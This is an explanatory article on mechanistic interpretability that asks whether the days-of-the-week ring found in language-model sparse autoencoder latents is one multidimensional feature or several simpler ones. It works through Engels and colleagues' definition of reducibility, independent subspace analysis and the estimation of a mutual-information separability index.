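# Testing whether a cluster in a neural network's representations is one feature or several simpler ones

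## Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers try to break the network's internal signals into parts whose meaning a person can describe, and they often find groups of parts that seem to belong together. The standard example is the days of the week, whose signals lie in calendar order around a circle in several language models. Such a group could be one unit with an internal shape or several simpler units that lie close to one another. The statistical and causal tests for distinguishing these cases rely on a few ideas about how networks store information.

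### Activation vectors and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds one list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models whose activation vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries respectively. Each vector is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries.

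A single entry of the vector rarely has a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features rather than neurons. A feature is a one-dimensional or multidimensional function of the input that the network represents. Whether a text is in French takes one dimension, while a location on a map takes two. Each feature is active on only some inputs.

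The most widely used account of how features sit inside activation vectors is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, every feature has its own direction in the space, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of those directions:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its value on the current input, which is zero when the feature is inactive. Early support came from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to that for "queen". It is less clear how far this generalises. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on one collection of such analogies but less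 than 30% on a larger one.

The hypothesis also contains two claims that are easy to confuse, as Chris Olah, one of its main proponents, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). One claim is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense: they combine by addition, and a stronger presence of a feature means a longer vector in the same direction. Olah considers the second claim much deeper, and it can hold for features with several dimensions. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all features that networks use are linear directions) from a weak one (some are), and they list the days of the week among the counterexamples to the strong version. That counterexample works only if the circle of days is one feature, so it depends on the results of the tests.

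### More features than dimensions

A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more features. Superposition is the proposal that networks store the extra features along directions that are only nearly at right angles. The usual measure of overlap between two directions is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For vectors of length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

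Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. Storing features in overlapping directions causes interference, because a readout for one feature also picks up some of another when that other feature is active. Rare features are seldom active together, so the network can tolerate this interference.

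Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that if at most k features are active at once, a width proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each one back with a dot product. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width. A non-linear readout can work with a smaller width, about k log(m/k).

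### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers don't know in advance which features a network holds in superposition or what their directions are. The most common tool for estimating both is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Each unit of an SAE is called a latent and has an encoder vector eᵢ, a bias bᵢ (a constant that shifts its threshold) and a decoder direction dᵢ. The SAE processes an activation vector x in two steps.

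The encoder first takes the dot product of x with each latent's encoder vector and adds the bias. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. What remains is the latent's activation strength:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds everything up, together with a constant vector b, to give the rebuilt vector x̂:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

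Training adjusts all of these vectors and biases to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases by λ for each unit of activation strength. Cunningham and colleagues fix the directions at length one, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, describes designs that drop the penalty and keep only the K largest strengths. The two-part objective remains in use, for instance in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

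An SAE usually has many more latents than the vector it reconstructs has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and analysed one with 4,096 latents in detail. Researchers hope that latents correspond to features, but the training objective doesn't require this. It rewards sparse and accurate reconstruction, and the sparsest reconstruction may divide the activations differently from the way the network does.

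A case with three latents in two dimensions is small enough to compute by hand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same arrangement of directions, 120 degrees apart, to illustrate superposition:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of these have a dot product of −0.5. Suppose each encoder vector equals its decoder direction, all biases are zero and λ is 0.1.

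| Activation vector | Dot products | Strengths after ReLU | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₂ = (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the SAE reconstructs the vector exactly. When two are active, they weaken each other, and the SAE recovers both at half their true strength. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, leaving the same vector as an input with no active features. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder could tell these last two cases apart.

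For the second row, a better encoder could set both strengths to 1 and rebuild (0.5, 0.87) exactly, at a penalty of 0.2. A fourth latent pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would also rebuild it exactly, but with a single strength of 1 and a penalty of 0.1. If that vector is common in the data, training therefore favours adding a latent for it, even though two existing directions already describe it completely.

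### PCA and mutual information

Most of the tests also use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical tool. PCA finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along two of these directions gives a flat picture of a cloud that may have hundreds of dimensions. PCA never returns more directions than the space has dimensions, so it cannot undo superposition by itself.

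Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For quantities a and b that take separate values, it is the sum over all pairs of values

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

where p stands for probability and the result is in bits. It is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent, and one bit for two fair coins that always land the same way up. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also registers curved relationships: on an evenly filled circle the horizontal and vertical positions have zero correlation, yet knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

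### The days-of-the-week ring

The running example comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took an SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and searched automatically for clusters of latents with similar decoder directions. The latents in one cluster fire on the days of the week. The researchers rebuilt the model's activation vectors using only this cluster's latents. The resulting vectors are the cluster's point cloud.

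The cloud forms a ring when plotted along its second and third principal components. The points gather at the corners of a heptagon, in calendar order, with almost none in between. The first component mostly reflects intensity, which appears in the plot as distance from the centre, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the full shape as a cone. They found similar rings for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

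At least three descriptions fit this picture. The ring could be one two-dimensional feature, "which day of the week", with the day stored as an angle. It could be seven one-dimensional features ("Monday", "Tuesday" and so on) that are never active together. Or the two axes of the plane could be independent coordinates, each with its own meaning, as latitude and longitude are. Engels and colleagues formally define a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are independent (the third description) or that do not occur together (the second).

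Geometry alone does not settle which description is right. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane are about 51 degrees apart, so neighbours have a dot product of 0.62. Under superposition, unrelated features are expected to be nearly at right angles, so this overlap favours reading the ring as one unit. But Garg and colleagues show that, in a wide enough layer, separate features can have highly correlated directions and still be read one at a time. Even within the plane, seven detectors with a bias of −0.7 would be enough to read each day separately. For a day stored at strength 1, the matching detector would give 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and its neighbours, at 0.62 − 0.7, would fall below zero and output nothing.

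Olah proposed continuity as a further clue in the *Circuits Updates*. If the model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would count in favour of a single multidimensional feature. Engels and colleagues found a shift of this kind in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a day towards the previous one and "very late" towards the next. Later measurements make this evidence look much weaker. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) combined 22 clock times with the seven days in prompts to Llama-3.1-8B. The days shifted in the same directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them about as far. The paper concludes that the model has seven discrete states around a circle. This counts against a continuous ring, but not necessarily against a single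 feature, since a two-dimensional feature can take just seven values.

### What depends on the answer

The same ring can therefore count as one, two or seven features, and the number of latents is a poor guide to which count is right. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats activation vectors as sums of features with any number of dimensions, and its experiments include a feature whose values form a circle. An SAE could slightly lower its loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each active on a smaller stretch, for the same reason that adding the fourth latent lowered the loss in the worked example. A larger SAE may thus use more latents without finding any new feature.

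Labels can also miss structure that spans several latents, because researchers usually label latents one at a time. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires, writes a description, and then uses that description to predict where else the latent will fire. A latent for Monday could score well on this test, and "Monday" would be a fair description of it, but the label would miss the order of the days, which no single latent carries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that individual latents respond to limited regions of the days-of-the-week shape, and concludes that only the group as a whole has geometric meaning.

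A wrong answer has practical consequences for steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by altering its activation vectors while it runs. If the days of the week are seven features, researchers would change Monday to Tuesday by removing one direction and adding another. If the days form a single ring, they would rotate the vector, and the points halfway through the rotation should be meaningful. If there are two independent coordinates, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other.

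Gupta and colleagues rotated the activation vector in equal steps around a ring fitted to layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. In prompts that ask for a time of day, moving partway towards the next day had almost no effect on the predicted hour. A change of the same size in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early" phrases, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Someone who assumed the ring encoded the time of day would therefore have steered in the wrong direction. The step-like pattern was weaker when they steered at layer 28, near the output, so even for this one example the answer may depend on the layer.

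## What it means for a feature to be reducible

Anyone can split a two-dimensional cloud of points into a horizontal part and a vertical part, but the split is only informative if the two parts behave like separate features. Engels and colleagues formalized this condition in a definition that depends only on how often each point occurs, not on what the points mean or whether the model uses them. An appendix to their paper gives an alternative definition based on interventions.

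### The formal definition

The definition treats a feature as a function f that maps each input on which the feature is active to a point in d-dimensional space. One of the paper's examples is a one-dimensional feature that is active on whole-number tokens and maps each token to its value.

To find out whether f is reducible, one rotates and shifts its points and then cuts each resulting list of numbers in two:

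Rf + c = (a, b)

R is an orthonormal matrix, so it rotates (or mirrors) the cloud without changing any distance or angle. The constant c moves the origin. The first k entries of the result form a, and the remaining d − k entries form b. In two dimensions, a and b are the coordinates along two perpendicular axes. R sets the angle of the axes, and c sets the point where they cross.

Let p(a, b) be the probability distribution of the rotated points, and p(a) and p(b) the distributions of each part taken alone. The feature is reducible if at least one choice of R, c and k meets one of two conditions. It is separable if the parts are statistically independent:

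p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)

It is a mixture if its distribution is a weighted sum of a lower-dimensional part and a remainder that does not overlap with it:

p(a, b) = w p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b)

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the share of points in the lower-dimensional part. The Dirac delta δ(b) puts all of that part's probability at b = 0, so its points vary only in a. The distribution p₂ covers all the other points. This notation comes from the first version of the paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). The published version replaces p₂ with p(a, b), which then appears on both sides of the equation. Taken literally, that would simplify to p(a, b) = p(a)δ(b), with every point in the lower-dimensional part, so the earlier notation is presumably what the researchers mean.

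All of these probabilities are computed only over inputs where the feature is active. Suppose a model represents latitude and longitude on place names, which make up 1% of tokens. Both coordinates are zero on the other 99%. If those tokens were included, a latitude of zero would predict a longitude of zero. This shared on-off pattern alone would add 0.08 bits of mutual information, so the two coordinates could never be exactly independent. Practically every sparse feature would also count as a mixture, because most of its probability would sit at a single point, as 99% does in this example.

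### Worked examples

Latitude and longitude are the paper's example of a separable feature. They occur together on every place name, so they are not a mixture, but Engels and colleagues still count them as two features if knowing a place's latitude reveals nothing about its longitude. (Real places only approximate this, since land in the far south lies at only some longitudes.) A normally distributed feature is also separable, whatever it encodes, because some rotation always makes its coordinates uncorrelated, and for a normal distribution uncorrelated coordinates are independent.

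Rotating the axes can make a feature's dependent coordinates independent. A hypothetical feature for the four seasons, all equally frequent, might have its points at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Here a is 1 a quarter of the time and b is 0 half the time. If the two coordinates were independent, the point (1, 0) would have probability 1/8, but its probability is 1/4, so they are dependent. After a 45-degree rotation, the points lie at (±0.71, ±0.71). Each coordinate then takes two equally likely values and every combination has probability 1/4, so the feature is separable. No rotation does this for the seven days, treated as seven single points. If their coordinates were independent, every combination of values would occur and the points would form a complete grid. The only grid with seven points is a straight line, which the days don't form.

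The paper's example of a mixture is a one-hot code for dog breeds, in which each breed has its own entry that is 1 for that breed and 0 for all others. With three breeds, a beagle might be (1, 0, 0), a poodle (0, 1, 0) and a terrier (0, 0, 1). If a is the first entry and b is the other two, then beagles have b = 0 and the other breeds have a = 0. The other breeds can be split again in the same way, into poodles and terriers.

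The paper describes a true multi-dimensional feature as one that can't be written as a sum of two independent features. Its formal condition for separability is narrower than this description implies, because R is a pure rotation. Suppose a network stores two independent features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, along directions 60 degrees apart. Together they fill a rhombus. Independent coordinates would fill a rectangle, and no rotation turns this rhombus into a rectangle, so the pair counts as irreducible under the formal condition. Under superposition, directions are usually only nearly at right angles, so small errors of this kind are to be expected.

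### Two readings of "not occurring together"

The wording of the mixture condition has a larger gap. In their prose, Engels and colleagues describe a mixture as two features that are never active at the same time, and they present this as equivalent to the non-overlap in the formula. The two are not equivalent. The formula requires that some inputs use a alone and that the remaining inputs lie elsewhere, but those remaining inputs may use a and b together. To match the prose, the remainder would also need a = 0:

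p(a, b) = w p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) δ(a)p₂(b)

The following cases show how much depends on the difference.

| Feature | Mixture according to the formula? | Mixture according to the prose? |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds in a one-hot code | Yes | Yes |
| Seven days, each a single point at a corner of a heptagon | Yes | No |
| A date on every input, plus a time of day on 60% of them | Yes | No |
| Points spread evenly around a continuous circle | No | No |

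For the days of the week, if one axis passes through Monday and Tuesday and all days are equally common, two-sevenths of the points have b = 0 and the other five-sevenths do not, which satisfies the formula. The prose description would require two perpendicular lines that cover all seven corners of the heptagon. A line passes through at most two corners, so two lines cover at most four.

A token names only one day or one dog breed, so both sets of values are mutually exclusive. A one-hot code gives each breed its own perpendicular direction, whereas the ring fits the seven days into a plane. The prose definition would therefore miss seven separate day features packed into two dimensions. The formula detects them because it allows one day to be split off at a time. However, it also counts the date with an optional time as reducible, even though the two parts occur together on most inputs.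 The same is true of every feature of two or more dimensions that takes a finite number of values, provided the values do not all lie on one line, because some axis always passes through some of the points and misses others.

The first version of the paper classes a cloud made up of a line and a two-dimensional blob as a mixture, even though the points in the blob use both coordinates. The formula is therefore the better guide to the intended meaning. But a yes-or-no test is of little use if every feature with finitely many values is a mixture, and what matters in practice is the share of points in the lower-dimensional part. So Engels and colleagues replace both conditions with measures of degree, a separability index and a mixture index.

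### The multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis

The definition is meant to support a revised account of how models store information. Under the one-dimensional superposition hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and any two directions have a dot product of at most some small number δ. Engels and colleagues replace the directions with subspaces:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Each fᵢ is now an irreducible feature with one or more dimensions, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace of the activation space. Unit vectors from different subspaces must have a dot product of at most δ in absolute value. This limit does not apply within a feature, so the large overlap between neighbouring days is allowed if they are values of one feature.

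The paper calls the new hypothesis a stricter version of the old one. That was clearly true of the first version of its statement, which added that any set of features must be mutually independent on the inputs where they are all active. The published statement omits this clause, although the surrounding text still mentions independence. Without the clause, someone could describe the ring as two one-dimensional features, "horizontal position" and "vertical position". Each would be irreducible, since a single number cannot be split further, and their directions would be perpendicular. The clause rules out this description because the two positions on a ring depend on each other. But the clause is probably too strong to hold exactly, since many properties of a text, such as its formality and the length of its words, are correlated without being one feature.

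Features with more dimensions also take up more room. To estimate how much, Engels and colleagues group nearly perpendicular directions into subspaces of up to q dimensions. The overlaps add up: directions that overlap by at most 0.1 produce planes that may overlap by as much as 0.25. Keeping the subspaces apart therefore requires directions that are closer to perpendicular, and fewer of those fit. For a model of width n, the guaranteed number of features falls from

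exp(C n δ²) to (1/q) exp(C n δ²/q²)

where C is a constant. If the first exponent were 40, there would be room for about 2 × 10¹⁷ directions but only about 11,000 planes, leaving aside a further change in C. They infer that models will use extra dimensions only where a concept needs them. The support for this is fairly weak. The figure is a minimum that one construction guarantees, their upper limit hardly falls as q grows, and the calculation assumes that every feature has the maximum number of dimensions. They acknowledge both the wide gap between the limits and the worst-case assumption.

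### Whether such features are "non-linear"

The title of the first version implied that circles of days and months were not linear. Part of the dispute that followed was about terminology, specifically the distinction Olah drew in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* between one-dimensional features and features that behave linearly. He also explained what linear behaviour requires of a feature with several dimensions. Such a feature can add to other features if its subspace is nearly perpendicular to theirs. The scaling requirement is more restrictive because every point on the shape must lie on a ray from the origin with a fixed meaning, so the meaning changes only when the angle does.

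On this account, earlier evidence for linearity still holds. A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off one direction) or a steering vector picks out one ray, and works whether or not that ray belongs to a larger feature. Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of mathematical linearity would send researchers "back to the drawing board". Engels and colleagues' definition omits the scaling requirement. A flat map of latitude and longitude centred on the origin fits their definition of a feature, but a longer vector on it means a different place. To meet Olah's requirement, the model would need a third dimension for intensity, which the cone of days appears to have.

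Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. They put "One-Dimensionally Linear" in the published paper's title and explain in a footnote that the features are linear in that each lies within a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. They now divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that model states are sparse sums of them, and they dispute only the first. The terminology is still changing. Garg and colleagues instead divide the hypothesis into linear representation (the network embeds features linearly) and linear accessibility (a linear readout can recover them).

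Jake Mendel of Apollo Research raised a more substantive objection in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024). He argued that if someone rebuilt an activation space from a perfect list of its features, giving them arbitrary but nearly perpendicular directions, the new space would contain every day of the week but lose their order, which he considered the interesting finding. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments on Mendel's post that the picture of independent, nearly perpendicular directions is wrong, but added that most of the clusters the team had inspected showed no obvious structure.

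The revised hypothesis only partly answers Mendel. It allows the days to share a plane but doesn't constrain their order within it. If a model placed Monday next to Thursday and shuffled the other days, the days would still occupy the same seven positions. If all days were equally frequent, p(a, b) would be the same, so the feature's reducibility would not change.

### Two features on one line

Some representations are non-linear in a stronger sense. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time, to memorise and repeat a sequence. Networks with 48 or 64 hidden units stored the token at each position by magnitude rather than direction. The researchers compare these representations to the layers of an onion. Any direction cuts through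 several layers, so no linear subspace holds one position alone. Networks with 128 or more units learned a separate subspace for each position.

For a simpler case, suppose a network uses one direction to store whether a text mentions food and whether it mentions a country. The sign of the value along that direction indicates whether the text mentions food, and a small magnitude indicates that it mentions a country.

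| Text mentions | Share of texts | Value on the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Food and a country | 25% | 0.5 |
| Food only | 25% | 2 |
| A country only | 25% | −0.5 |
| Neither | 25% | −2 |

The two facts are independent, and the next layer can read both. A threshold at zero detects food, and the magnitude of f, which equals ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f), detects countries. A linear probe would find food easily, but ranking texts by their value of f would do no better than chance at finding countries, because half of the texts without a country rank above all those with one and half rank below.

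This pair is irreducible under the definition, even though it would count as two features by any ordinary standard. The cloud has one dimension, so the only possible "rotation" is a flip, and there is no second coordinate to split off. Studying a larger cluster that contains this direction would not help, because a rotation moves the line as a whole.

Allowing some non-linear splits, such as one into sign and magnitude, would help, but allowing all of them would make the definition too broad to be useful. For any cloud that fills an area smoothly, one can replace each point's horizontal position with its percentile among all points, and its vertical position with its percentile among points at the same horizontal position. These two percentiles are always independent, so every such cloud would count as separable.

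Allowing only rotations also keeps together things that most researchers would not want to split. In the cone of days, the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the intensity. If every day occurs with the same range of intensities, the two are independent, but no rotation separates them. On Olah's account that is the right result, because intensity is a property of a feature and not a second feature. The same reasoning could apply to the line. If its sign stood for positive or negative sentiment and its magnitude for the strength of that sentiment, the four values and their frequencies could be exactly those in the table, and one feature would be a reasonable description. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know which texts produce each value, or what changes in the model's output when the value changes.

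## Splitting a cluster into independent parts

Engels and colleagues' separability condition counts statistically independent parts of a cloud, such as latitude and longitude, as separate features. *A survey of dimensionality reduction techniques* (2014) notes that uncorrelated variables are not always independent. For example, the four seasons have uncorrelated but dependent coordinates on their original axes.

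### Independent components and independent subspaces

Signal processing used independence this way long before anyone studied language models. Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from several recordings, each a different weighted sum of the same hidden sources, and looks for a linear transformation that recovers the sources. Its main assumption is that the sources are independent. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, explain that this removes an ambiguity of PCA. PCA finds uncorrelated coordinates, but once they are rescaled to equal variance, any rotation leaves them uncorrelated. Requiring independence usually singles out one set of axes.

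In ordinary ICA, each source is a single number that varies over time. Cardoso's *Multidimensional independent component analysis* (1998) extended the method to components with several dimensions and tried it on heart recordings. In *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information* (2004), Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues analysed a recording from eight electrodes on the abdomen and chest of a pregnant woman. They rotated the eight channels until the outputs were as independent as possible. Most pairs of outputs then had mutual information close to zero, but the first two stayed clearly dependent and both showed the mother's heartbeat, so the researchers concluded that these two belonged to one source. The argument about clusters in a language model has the same form, although the researchers knew beforehand that their recording came from two hearts.

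Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, looked for groups of image filters instead of single ones. They made the groups' norms as independent as possible, where a group's norm is the length of the image's projection onto that group's subspace. The resulting norms behaved like complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge largely regardless of its exact position. The norm therefore shows how strongly a pattern is present, and the direction within the subspace shows which version of it is present, a layout similar to that of the cone of days.

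Many of these methods fixed the size of the groups in advance, and it was unclear whether the groups they found were the only possible ones. Theis addressed both problems in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (2006) by defining irreducibility. A random vector is irreducible if no invertible linear transformation splits off a lower-dimensional part that is independent of the rest. Theis proved that a random vector splits into irreducible, independent parts in only one way, apart from the order of the parts and linear changes of coordinates within each. The theorem requires the vector to have a covariance matrix and no normally distributed independent part. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* also makes irreducibility the key condition and does not restrict the sizes of the groups.

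Without such a theorem, the parts could be a product of the algorithm. Theis mixed a two-dimensional irreducible source with a one-dimensional one and ran three standard ICA algorithms 100 times each. No run recovered the original mixing matrix, because the algorithms assume three independent one-dimensional sources and the data had only two independent parts.

Theis allows any invertible transformation, whereas Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts. The rhombus formed by two independent features 60 degrees apart is therefore reducible under Theis's definition but not under theirs. To deal with this, ICA researchers usually whiten the data first, by applying PCA and then rescaling every axis to the same variance. This turns the rhombus into a square, and a rotation can then separate the two features.

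### The separability index

Real point clouds are never exactly independent, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a cloud comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

The units have a concrete meaning. If someone encodes a and b separately and ignores the connection between them, I(a; b) is the average number of bits this wastes per input. The researchers estimate the index for two-dimensional clouds as follows:

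1. Subtract the mean and divide every point by the same number, so that the average squared length is 2. Each coordinate then has a variance of 1 on average.
2. Rotate the cloud by one of 1,000 angles.
3. Clip the points to a 6 by 6 square around the origin and divide the square into 40 by 40 cells, each 0.15 wide.
4. Use the share of points in each cell as p(a, b) and the row and column totals as p(a) and p(b), and put these into the formula for mutual information.
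5. Repeat for the other angles and keep the lowest result.

The angles only need to cover a quarter turn, because turning further swaps the axes or reverses them. The first step rescales the whole cloud by the same factor in every direction, so it doesn't whiten the data.

For simple clouds, one can calculate the mutual information exactly, without any bins or sampling.

| Cloud | Lowest value over all angles (bits) | Highest value (bits) |
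|---|---|---|
| Four seasons at the corners of a square | 0 | 2 |
| Normal cloud, coordinates correlated at 0.9 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Round normal cloud | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent uniform features 60 degrees apart | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Seven equally common days, each a single point | 1.95 | 2.81 |
| Evenly filled circle without noise | Infinite | Infinite |

For the days, the lowest value occurs when one axis is a mirror axis of the heptagon, for instance the line through Monday and the centre. The other six days then form three pairs with equal values of a, so a takes four values with probabilities 1/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The second coordinate takes seven different values and so identifies the day, which also fixes a. The mutual information therefore equals the whole uncertainty about a:

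(1/7) log₂ 7 + (6/7) log₂ 3.5 = 1.95 bits

At any other angle, each coordinate identifies the day by itself, and the result is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits.

On a perfect circle, each coordinate fixes the other to one of two exact values, so their mutual information is infinite. The procedure gives a finite estimate that depends on its bins. With unlimited data, a 40 by 40 grid gives about 2.5 bits, and bins half as wide give about 3. Stögbauer and colleagues had the same problem when they included a sine wave and a cosine wave of the same frequency among seven signals. They estimated about 4 nats for that pair alone but only 0.72 nats for all seven signals together (a nat is 1.44 bits). The total should be at least as large as the value for any pair, but the seven-dimensional estimate could not resolve such fine detail. In the same paper, adding noise to two mixed uniform signals flattened the curve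 of mutual information against angle and moved its lowest point. A high index therefore shows strong dependence, but comparing exact values means little unless the bins and the noise level are the same.

Engels and colleagues don't set a fixed threshold either. In their synthetic tests, they call a minimum of about 0.37 bits "medium" for one cloud, and for two others they take anything below 0.5 bits as a sign that the cloud is probably separable. The rhombus would count as probably separable under the 0.5-bit standard, so allowing only rotations may matter less in practice than in the formal definition.

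### Normal clouds

A normally distributed cloud is always separable, so its index is zero. If the cloud's two coordinates have correlation r, their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²), which is 1.20 bits at r = 0.9. Rotating to the principal components makes both the correlation and the mutual information zero. If a network stored some inseparable two-dimensional quantity with normally distributed values, the index would still classify it as two features.

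It would also be unclear which two axes to use, because a round normal cloud has independent coordinates at every angle. Theis handles this by treating all the normally distributed directions as one block, which is unique even though the axes within it are not.

Detecting this problem requires looking at the whole curve, not just its lowest value. Stögbauer and colleagues, whose method is the closest forerunner of the index, estimated mutual information at about 150 angles and compared the minimum with the average. Two normally distributed signals gave a flat curve near zero. The sine and cosine waves gave a flat curve at a high value, as expected for a circle. A sharp minimum close to zero is much better evidence for two particular features than a flat curve.

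Even then, the cloud needs to be whitened first. The correlated normal cloud in the table has a sharp minimum only because it is longer in one direction than the other, and whitening would remove that minimum. *Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry* (2022) explains that, as the axes change, the mutual information depends on the correlation between the coordinates and on how far each coordinate is from a normal distribution. Once whitening removes the correlation, a normal cloud has the same mutual information at every angle.

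### Bias in small samples

The histogram estimate is too high on average for diffuse clouds. Even if a and b are independent, a finite sample never fills the cells in exactly the expected proportions, and the formula counts every deviation as dependence. In large samples, the expected error is approximately

(K_ab − K_a − K_b + 1) / (2N) nats

where N is the number of points, K_ab is the number of cells that can contain points, and K_a and K_b are the numbers of columns and rows that can. If all 1,600 cells are in play, this becomes (39 × 39)/(2N). For 10,000 points, the error is 0.076 nats, or 0.11 bits.

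For 1,000 points, the formula gives 1.1 bits, but the approximation is poor when there are more cells than points. A direct calculation for a round normal cloud gives roughly 0.7 bits. The true value is zero, yet this estimate is still above the 0.5 bits that Engels and colleagues took as a sign of separability.

The error is much smaller for clouds that occupy few cells. Seven exact points along a mirror axis occupy seven cells, four columns and seven rows, so the numerator is only −3. The noise-free circle passes through 76 cells, and its error at 1,000 points is about 0.03 bits. Small samples therefore raise the scores of the clouds that should score near zero, and a rare cluster can look less separable than a common one because it has fewer points. Engels and colleagues describe no correction for this. Clusters can be compared fairly only if they have similar numbers of points or after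 subtracting the bias.

### Other measures of dependence

The simplest correction is a permutation test, which shuffles the values of b among the inputs while leaving the values of a in place. This keeps the distribution of each coordinate the same but removes any dependence between them, so any mutual information still measured is bias. To test the index, one would rotate the cloud to its best angle, shuffle b there, and repeat the search over 1,000 angles for each shuffled cloud, because the original cloud also had 1,000 chances of a low result. If the real index is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

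With enough data, however, a permutation test will detect some dependence between the parts of almost any cluster. If two yes-or-no features agreed on 51% of 100,000 inputs, the test would easily detect their dependence, although they share only 0.0003 bits of information. The test is therefore better for estimating the bias in a mutual information estimate than for deciding whether a cluster is one feature.

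Stögbauer and colleagues avoid bins altogether. For each point, they find the smallest rectangle around it that contains its k nearest neighbours. They then count how many points lie within the rectangle's width on the first axis (n_a) and within its height on the second (n_b). The estimate is

I = ψ(k) − 1/k − ⟨ψ(n_a) + ψ(n_b)⟩ + ψ(N)

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the angle brackets denote an average over all points. If the coordinates are dependent, few other points share a similar a or a similar b with a given point, so the counts are low and the estimate is high. In all their tests, the systematic error disappeared when the coordinates were independent, which is where the histogram does worst. A larger k reduces random error but increases systematic error for dependent coordinates.

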